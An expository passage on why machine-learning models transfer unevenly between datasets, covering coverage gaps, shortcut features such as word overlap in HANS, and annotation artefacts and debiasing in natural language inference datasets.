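Judging by coverage alone, a model trained on a broad, hard dataset should therefore transfer well to a narrow, easy one, and transfer in the other direction should be poor. Most of the image results fit this pattern. A model that does well on a harder dataset but fails on an easier one is an exception, either because something other than coverage causes the failure or because the easier dataset contains cases that the harder one lacks.

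The version of the Bhopal data with only two-wheelers is an example of missing cases. Although it came from crowded, irregular streets, the model trained on it failed to recognise ordinary cars in orderly ones. In a milder example, a network trained on SVHN, the broader of the two digit datasets, misclassifies 30% of MNIST, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on MNIST itself. House numbers are mostly printed or moulded, so SVHN probably contains few examples of handwriting, which is all that MNIST contains. A dataset that is broad overall can vary widely in colour, lighting and background but little in the shapes of its digits.

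The same question arises for SNLI and SICK. Many of SICK's pairs depend on negation or quantifiers, and SNLI's workers were not instructed to write such pairs. If thin coverage caused the failure, the errors should be concentrated on those constructions, and adding a modest number of such pairs to the training data, labelled by SNLI's rule, should remove most of the errors. If the model also fails on constructions that are common in SNLI, the cause must be what the model learned from them.

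## Shortcut features

A model can also fail on kinds of cases that its training data covers well, because it learned the wrong rule from them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution data. The paper's example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures that follow this pattern, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it learned the positions instead of the shapes.

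Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures, where the moons are smaller. A network could therefore learn a rule based on any of these features, and an in-distribution test cannot show which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals.

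A shortcut causes a directional gap when only one of the two datasets has it. A small calculation shows how large the gap can be.

### Two features and three datasets

Suppose that positive and negative labels are equally common and that a model can use two features, each of which indicates one of the two labels for each example. The core feature determines the label, but the model detects it imperfectly, so the detected feature indicates the correct label 90% of the time in every dataset. The shortcut indicates the correct label 98% of the time in dataset A and 50% of the time in dataset B, where it is useless. The two features' errors are independent.

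The best classifier adds up the evidence from both features, giving each a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

weight of the core feature = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

weight of the shortcut in A = ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89

weight of the shortcut in B = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

In A, the shortcut is stronger evidence than the core feature, so the best classifier for A always follows the shortcut. It scores 98% on A and 50% on B. The best classifier for B ignores the shortcut and scores 90% on both datasets.

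If the shortcut is right only 20% of the time in a third dataset, C, the classifier trained on A still uses it and scores 20%, far below chance.

| Source | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |

*Accuracy of the best classifier for each source, in per cent.*

B is harder than A by native score, and it is the better source by both drop and shortfall. The drop is 48 points from A to B and zero from B to A, and the shortfall is 40 points from A to B and 8 from B to A. The 8-point shortfall is hardly a defect in the model trained on B, because it comes from a rule that works only on A.

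The result also fits the coverage bound from the previous section. Cases in which the shortcut is wrong make up 2% of A and 50% of B, so they are 25 times as common in B, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 25 × 2% = 50%. The classifier trained on A has this maximum error rate on B. More data from A would not help, because following the shortcut is the best rule for A. This differs from ordinary thin coverage, where more source data helps, though slowly.

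A score well below chance, as on C, is evidence of a shortcut, because a model that had learned nothing relevant to the target would score about 50%. But a reversed shortcut doesn't always make transfer better in one direction than the other. If the shortcut were right only 2% of the time in C, the best classifier for C would answer the opposite of the shortcut, scoring 98% on C and 2% on A. Transfer would then fail equally in both directions. Transfer is asymmetric when the shortcut is more predictive than the core feature in one dataset but not in the other.

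How much a shortcut harms transfer also depends on how much core evidence the model can extract. Suppose a stronger model uses a second, independent core feature that is also right 90% of the time. When the two core features agree, their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the shortcut's. Trained on A, this model scores 90% on B, the same as if it had been trained on B. So a shortcut that ruins transfer for one model may do little harm to another trained on the same data.

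### Why a network may follow the weaker predictor

In this calculation, a classifier follows the shortcut only because it is more reliable than the core feature. Neural networks sometimes follow a shortcut even when it is less reliable.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They built artificial datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In one, a single threshold on the first feature predicts the label with 95% accuracy. Every other feature predicts the label perfectly, but positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands along each one, so a classifier needs several thresholds to use it.

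Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, although 100% was possible. To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to about 50%, while shuffling all the banded features together had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, networks of the same sizes learned the banded features and reached 100%. The original networks therefore had enough examples and capacity to learn the perfect features, but the simpler, less reliable feature prevented this. A search over the learning rate and three other training settings made no difference.

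The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not affect their output, even though one of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

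These datasets are artificial, with an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used such data because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

A network may prefer a feature for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). For each example, they generated two hidden quantities, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it at most that often. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers, multiplying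 the shortcut by a larger factor to make it more available. Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent because the two features were correlated, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier would.

When the features were equally reliable, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less reliable. For a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, excess reliance on the shortcut grew with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear units showed little excess reliance.

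Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

scale × distance of the class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations.

That distance is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the less reliable feature has more influence once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the threshold is rough, but it shows how a feature that is somewhat more available could have more influence than one that is somewhat more reliable.

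In photographs, a feature's size has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on images of birds against backgrounds of land or water, in which the kind of bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the networks' accuracy fell on images in which the background contradicted the bird, much more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those images.

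Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, compared two shortcuts in photographs, the background and an added watermark. Networks relied more on the background. On altered images, networks trained with both shortcuts did better than those trained with the background alone but worse than those trained with the watermark alone. Zhao and colleagues warn that removing a weak shortcut may leave a model more dependent on a strong one. Predicting how well a model will transfer therefore requires knowing both how reliable each feature is in a dataset and which features that kind of model picks up easily.

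### A harder dataset with a shortcut of its own

In the calculation with A and B, the harder dataset was the safer source because it had no useful shortcut, but hard datasets can have shortcuts too. Suppose that in a hard dataset H the core feature is difficult to read and right only 80% of the time, while a shortcut is right 85% of the time. In an easy dataset E, the core feature is right 99% of the time and the shortcut is useless. The best classifier for H follows the shortcut, because the shortcut has a weight of 1.73 and the core feature has a weight of 1.39. This classifier scores 85% on H and 50% on E. The best classifier for E scores 99% on E and 80% on H.

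A model trained on H falls 49 points short on E, while a model trained on E falls only 5 points short on H. A model can therefore match the best possible score on a hard test set and still fail on an easy one, because it never used the feature that makes the easy cases easy.

The best-known real example comes from natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. They counted 2,158 such pairs in the training set labelled entailment and 261 with another label, so this shortcut gives the right answer 89% of the time. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut. McCoy and colleagues think exceptions are scarce because of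 how crowdworkers write hypotheses.

Together, these pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy, so MultiNLI's own test score is almost no help in detecting the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. Half the pairs are entailments, and the set has three parts. In the word-overlap part, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as when "The doctor was paid by the actor" is paired with "The doctor paid the actor". In the subsequence part, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is paired with "The actor danced". In the constituent part, that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the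 actor ran". None of these three examples is an entailment. HANS does not distinguish contradiction from neutral, so either answer counts as "not entailed".

Four models trained on MultiNLI got 93% to 100% of the entailed pairs right in every part of the test set. They also almost always answered "entailment" on the other pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | Word overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
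|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

*Accuracy in per cent after training on MultiNLI, from McCoy and colleagues.*

Decomposable Attention ignores word order, and SPINN works from a parse of each sentence. BERT's average over both classes is about 55%, close to chance, but it follows a consistent rule rather than guessing. Only the separate scores for each class show this.

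HANS is easier than MultiNLI by native score but harder by human accuracy. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set, increasing its size by 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists scored 97% on HANS. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead human readers, but the crowdworkers did about equally well on both classes, at 75% and 77%, so they weren't using the models' shortcut.

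Measured against the native score of 100%, BERT's shortfall from MultiNLI to HANS is about 45 points. McCoy and colleagues did not train a model on HANS alone, so they did not measure transfer in the other direction. Such a model would probably do badly on MultiNLI, because HANS's 30 templates leave out most of English.

Two findings suggest that BERT fails on HANS because of a shortcut, although the rarity of such sentences in MultiNLI could also explain part of the failure. First, unfamiliarity alone would cause errors in both classes, but nearly all of the errors are in one. Second, in further experiments, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added training pairs and tested BERT on those. BERT's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", even though it had not trained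 on that template. Training on other kinds of pairs had been enough to stop it from applying the general rule.

The repair also created a new shortcut. When the added data contained passive premises only in pairs that were not entailed, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". Adding contrary examples works only if they don't contain a new pattern that predicts the label.

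### Differences between training runs and later models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the word-overlap pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps.

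According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the runs that did relatively well on word overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss (regions of low training error). MultiNLI evidently allows at least two quite different solutions with the same score, and chance determines which one a run finds. This is another reason to average transfer scores over several runs.

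Larger and better-trained models of the same family did much better. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that models trained on MultiNLI had an overall HANS accuracy, averaged over three runs, of 54.0% for BERT-base, 72.0% for BERT-large and 80.0% for the large size of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. The training procedure also mattered, since BERT-base averaged 69% with a different training program.

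Improvement was uneven across the classes and parts. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that RoBERTa scored 99.7% on the entailed pairs and 55.5% on the others. It had nearly stopped relying on the broadest version of the shortcut, scoring 95.6% on word overlap, but it still relied on narrower versions, scoring 68.1% on subsequences and 69.2% on constituents.

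By 2023, some models did better on the word-overlap part of HANS than on their own source dataset. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), the language model DeBERTa-v3-base scored 89.7% on MultiNLI and 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS. T5-11B, trained on SNLI, scored 92.1% on SNLI and 99.0% on the same part of HANS. One possible reason, based on the two-feature calculation, is that a model gives the core feature more weight when it reads sentence structure more reliably, so word overlap no longer decides the answer.

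Size alone did not guarantee success, though. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a language model with 530 billion parameters that scored only slightly above chance on HANS without examples in the prompt, but much better with them. The model was not trained on MultiNLI for this test, so its low score shows a bias in how it answered rather than a shortcut learned from that dataset.

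None of these results is for a leading model of 2026. A model from before 2023 had almost solved the word-overlap part, so today's far stronger models very probably handle it. That earlier model was further from solving the other two parts. In *UNMASK* (2026), the older BERT-base with ordinary training again scored only 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs that are not entailed, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

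### When a stronger correlation helps

The standard remedy for a shortcut is to balance the training data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found cases where balancing was the worst choice. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples in which the two agreed. They tested separately on lists where the shortcut agreed with the label and lists where it didn't.

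With 70% or 90% agreement, one-layer models scored 0.90 to 1.00 on the consistent cases and 0.01 to 0.20 on the contrary ones. This gap lasted through 15,000 passes over the training data. Two-layer models with two attention heads (the components that combine information from different positions in the list) behaved very differently. Chou and Hoang counted how many of 30 runs ever reached 100% on the contrary cases.

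| Agreement in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 43 |
| 90% | 0 | 77 |

*Percentage of 30 training runs that reached a perfect score on the contrary cases, from Chou and Hoang.*

Chou and Hoang explain this through the gradient, the signal by which each example adjusts the network during training. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the consistent examples have almost no error left and so contribute almost no gradient, while the contrary examples still have large errors. At 90% agreement, the contrary examples produced about 9 times as much gradient as the consistent ones in the one-layer, one-head model and 17 times as much in the two-layer, two-head model. They suggest that the larger network has enough capacity to learn the correct rule in response, while in the smaller one the two rules compete for the same parameters.

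This is consistent with the two-feature calculation, which gives the best classifier for a dataset but not the one that training finds. With balanced data, the shortcut is useless and the correct rule is still perfect, yet the two-layer, two-head models never fully learned the correct rule. If the goal is a perfect score on contrary cases, the balanced dataset is the better source for the one-layer model in the table but the worse source for the two-layer one, so the direction of a gap can depend on the size of the model.

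The benefit was just as large when the shortcut was the first number in the list instead of the largest, but it may not extend far beyond these tasks. When the task was to give the remainder of the sum after division by 3, with the largest number again as the shortcut, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer model in 27%. The count also includes runs that reached a perfect score and then lost it. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later fell back to near the shortcut's performance. Chou and Hoang observed the gradients but did not intervene on them, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

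### Whether source and target scores rise together

People usually choose between models by their scores on the source. Whether this also selects the model that transfers best depends on how the models differ. In the two-feature calculation, imagine a classifier that follows the shortcut in a share w of the disagreements, chosen at random, and the core feature in the rest:

score on A = 90 + 8w

score on B = 90 − 40w

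A classifier that relies more on the shortcut loses five points on B for every point it gains on A. But if two classifiers have the same w below 1, the one that detects the core feature more accurately scores higher on both datasets.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear regression. Adding a shortcut feature to a model reduces its error on the source and increases its error on the target if the feature's relation to the label changes enough between the two.

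Teney and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real data. Their main example is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data, with ten random seeds. In nearly all the networks, more passes brought slightly higher accuracy on the source and lower accuracy on the target. The differences on the source were tiny, so they also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another, which produced a wider range of accuracies. Source and target accuracy rose together up to a point, after which target accuracy fell as source accuracy kept rising. They also found inverse patterns, to differing extents, in four of five other datasets.

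The opposing evidence covers more models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues reported that source and target accuracy follow an almost straight line across many models, once both are suitably rescaled. Wenzel and colleagues found in 2022 that this holds for only some datasets, but they never saw an inverse relation. They advised people who want robust models to concentrate on reducing in-distribution error.

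Teney and colleagues reply that such studies sample models in a way that hides the trade-off. To show this, they took their own Camelyon17 results, kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The inverse pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical line in which models with the same source accuracy had widely different target accuracy. Earlier studies could therefore have missed inverse relations, but this result doesn't establish how often they did, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate.

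The results for MultiNLI and HANS show all three patterns. RoBERTa-large is more accurate than BERT-base on both, scoring 90.3% against 83.7% on MultiNLI and 80.0% against 54.0% on HANS. Among 100 runs of BERT-base, MultiNLI accuracy hardly varies, while accuracy on the contrary word-overlap pairs ranges over 50 points. *UNMASK*, which finds likely shortcuts automatically so that training can discount them, lowered BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.6% to 83.7% but raised it on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Someone choosing by MultiNLI score would have picked the better model family, had no basis for choosing among runs of the same model, and rejected the version that relied less on shortcuts.

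## Annotation artefacts

Some shortcuts arise from the way people produce a dataset. SNLI's workers, for example, had to write a hypothesis to fit each of three labels. They found quick ways to do this, which left patterns in the wording called annotation artefacts. A model can often use these patterns to guess the label from the hypothesis without reading the premise. Artefacts can affect a directional gap through both datasets, because they change what a model learns from the source and raise the native score of a target that contains them.

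### Traces in the wording

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates three annotator habits with one premise from SNLI, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis leaves out detail: "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral one adds a motive the premise doesn't mention: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". The contradiction adds a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

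The same habits recur throughout the dataset. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the premise probably had "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral hypotheses contain more modifiers ("tall", "sad") and superlatives ("first", "favorite"), which add plausible details that the premise doesn't confirm. Contradictions often contain "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" is another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

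Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. Neutral hypotheses have a median of 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This word overlap is the shortcut behind the failures on HANS, and a model can use it only if it sees the premise.

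SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For a premise about two dogs in a field, the worked example gives "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well their wording predicts the labels. It got 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so the classifier has to combine many clues. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, independently found that SNLI's hypotheses predict its labels.

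### Hypothesis-only scores on ten datasets

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of NLI dataset. In elicited datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In judged datasets, programs paired the sentences and people labelled the pairs. In recast datasets, programs converted data from another language task.

| Dataset | Kind | Hypothesis-only model | Most common label |
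|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Poliak and colleagues. MultiNLI scores are for the development set with the same genres as the training set.*

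A hypothesis-only model gains the most over the constant answer on SNLI, 34.7 points. Its gain on SPR, 21 points, is about as large as on MultiNLI but has a different source. SPR's hypotheses state properties of things named in a sentence, and a model can predict without the premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In FN+, automatic word replacement made many hypotheses ungrammatical, and the ungrammatical ones were more often not entailed. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the hypothesis predicts the label, but one has to read the sentences to tell whether annotators' habits are the reason.

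### One dataset's artefact in another dataset

For transfer, it matters whether clues from the source dataset still predict labels in the target. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on four datasets. They measured AUC, averaged over the three labels. A label's AUC is the probability that a classifier scores the label higher on a random example that has it than on one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower AUC means the clues point to the wrong label more often than the right one.

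| Source | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.850 | 0.631 | 0.625 | 0.508 |
| MultiNLI | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.459 |

*AUC of hypothesis-only models, averaged over five runs, from Zhang and colleagues. MultiNLI scores are for the same genres as the training set.*

The artefacts of SNLI and MultiNLI help a model on each other's test sets, as expected, since the two datasets were written by nearly the same procedure. They also help on SICK, although nobody wrote SICK's hypotheses to fit a label. Negation is a likely reason, since SICK's makers and SNLI's workers both often used it to create contradictions.

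On JOCI, the SNLI artefacts barely help or hurt a model, and the MultiNLI artefacts mislead it. Programs generated JOCI's hypotheses, and people then rated how likely each one was, given the premise. The premises in this test came from SNLI, so a shared source of premises doesn't guarantee shared clues in the hypotheses.

The SICK result seems to conflict with *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, in which Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) found that an SNLI-trained hypothesis-only model was less accurate on SICK than always giving the same label. They concluded that the two datasets have different biases. The findings can both be correct because AUC only measures whether the classifier ranks examples in the right order, while accuracy also depends on how often it gives each label. A classifier trained on three equally common labels has poor accuracy when more than half the target's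 pairs have the same label. The SNLI clues carry some information on SICK, but too little to beat always giving the most common label.

This example shows how helpful, neutral and misleading artefacts affect transfer in each direction. Suppose two labels are equally common, and every model can label 80% of the pairs in any dataset correctly without using artefacts. It guesses on the remaining 20%. In dataset A, an artefact makes the guess right 70% of the time, so A's native score (from training and testing on A) is 80 + 20 × 0.7 = 94%. The second dataset can have the same artefact, no artefact, or a reversed artefact, for which the opposite guess is right 70% of the time.

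| Artefact in the other dataset | Shortfall from A to the other | Shortfall from the other to A |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Reversed | 8 | 8 |

*Percentage points.*

Only a neutral artefact produces a gap. A model trained on the dataset without the artefact scores 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90 on both datasets. On A that is 4 points below the native score, although the model has every skill that an A-trained model has. The drop shows the opposite asymmetry, since the A-trained model loses 4 points when it moves to the other dataset and the other model loses none when it moves to A. The raw transfer scores are equal. If the A-trained model also follows the artefact on pairs that it could label by skill, transfer from A gets worse too, as in the two-feature calculation for shortcuts.

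### The inflated native score of SNLI

Part of the shortfall on SNLI may therefore arise because the model can no longer exploit an artefact, not because it has less skill. To see how much artefacts contribute to native scores, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy part, containing the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, containing the rest.

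| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Hard | SNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

*Native accuracy in per cent, from Gururangan and colleagues. MultiNLI scores are for the same genres as the training set.*

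The Hard score underestimates skill. The classifier guessed wrong from the hypothesis on every Hard pair, so its wording often suggests a wrong label. Hard pairs may also be more difficult for unrelated reasons.

If SNLI had the same share of Easy pairs as MultiNLI (53.9% instead of 67.0%), ESIM would score about 82.8 on it instead of 85.8. On this rough estimate, SNLI's additional artefacts account for 3 of the 11.7 points by which ESIM's native score on SNLI exceeds its native score on MultiNLI.

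In the SNLI and MultiNLI matrix, the shortfall was 1.5 to 4.9 points larger for models trained on MultiNLI than for those trained on SNLI. An artefact bonus of 3 points would matter for differences of this size. Hypothesis-only models show the same asymmetry. Compared with the native AUC, they lose 0.20 when trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, and 0.09 when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI.

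Another result from Zhang and colleagues allows a check. They trained DIIN so that the artefacts no longer helped, by giving each training example the weight

weight = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

where P is the probability that a hypothesis-only model assigns to the correct label. An example with an obvious give-away counts for little, and one whose wording suggests a wrong label counts for a lot. Because tiny probabilities would produce huge weights, they added a smoothing term. With the right amount of smoothing, the AUC of hypothesis-only models trained this way was close to 0.5 on all four datasets.

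If lost artefacts caused most of the difference in shortfall, removing them from both models should shrink that difference. With ordinary training, DIIN's shortfall was 18.5 points from MultiNLI to SNLI and 14.3 points from SNLI to MultiNLI. With weighted training, the shortfalls were 17.6 and 12.2 points. The difference grew from 4.2 to 5.4 points, which doesn't support the idea that SNLI's artefacts explain the asymmetry. However, weighting also lowered DIIN's native accuracy by 8.0 points on SNLI and 9.5 on MultiNLI, so it may have removed useful evidence along with the artefacts.

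The case against artefacts as the explanation is stronger for SICK, where BERT trained on SNLI fell 29.8 points short. SNLI's clues help slightly on SICK, so they don't mislead the model. Clues in the hypotheses also don't appear to inflate SICK's native score, since a hypothesis-only model trained on SICK did no better than always giving the same answer.

### Whether debiasing improves transfer

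Debiasing is training that discourages a model from using a known artefact. The three cases suggest that it should help where the artefact misleads the model and hurt where the source and target datasets share the artefact. The results for DIIN mostly fit this prediction.

| Source and target | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MultiNLI | 62.0 | 54.5 |
| MultiNLI to SNLI | 68.5 | 61.4 |
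| SNLI to SICK | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| MultiNLI to SICK | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| SNLI to JOCI | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| MultiNLI to JOCI | 41.2 | 48.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues, with the smoothing that brought hypothesis-only AUC closest to 0.5.*

The one large gain, 7.4 points, was on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, the only pairing in which the artefacts mislead. Scores between SNLI and MultiNLI fell by more than 7 points in both directions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains on SICK to better learning of meaning, but differences of half a point are too small to show whether that is right. With less smoothing, the SNLI-trained model's accuracy on JOCI fell to 39.7%.

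Belinkov and colleagues tried two other methods. The first adds a classifier that predicts the label from the model's encoding of the hypothesis, and adjusts the encoding to make this classifier worse. The second does something similar with randomly swapped premises. They first tested both methods on an artificial task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it, while both methods reached 100% at strong enough settings.

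On real data the gains were much smaller. After training on SNLI, the first method improved accuracy on 9 of 12 test sets, usually by less than 2 points. It made no difference on ADD-1 and reduced accuracy on SciTail and on the Hard part of SNLI. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings for each target using labelled examples from that target.

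The second method helped on only 5 of the 12, including a large gain on SICK, where accuracy rose from 25.6% to 56.8%. But always giving the most common label scores 56.9% on SICK, so the model may simply have learned to do that nearly every time. Gains in transfer score need to be compared with this baseline before they are treated as gains in skill.

Later methods gave broadly similar results. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports better generalisation to 12 datasets from using several hypothesis-only classifiers at once. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI. Four methods aimed at hypothesis-only bias changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.7 points. The two datasets share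 many artefacts, so debiasing can do little to raise accuracy on MultiNLI.

Another approach is to prevent artefacts during data collection. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki et al., 2020) tested four new writing procedures, including one in which workers edited pre-filled text. All four reduced artefacts but, at least with 8,500 examples per procedure, none produced a better training set than the original procedure when the trained models were used as a starting point for other language tasks.

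### Whether models rely on the artefacts they could use

A hypothesis-only classifier can use only the wording of the hypothesis. A model that also sees the premise may learn the task properly despite the artefacts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make this objection and test it by changing the premise. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise puts her in the Sahara, which entails it.

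They edited 300 SNLI pairs in this way, choosing pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. RoBERTa trained on SNLI got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label, so it clearly used the premise. But its average was 73%, well below its 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set, and it got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It may have relied on an artefact there, because extra detail in the hypothesis is a typical sign of the neutral label, and the edits left that detail in place.

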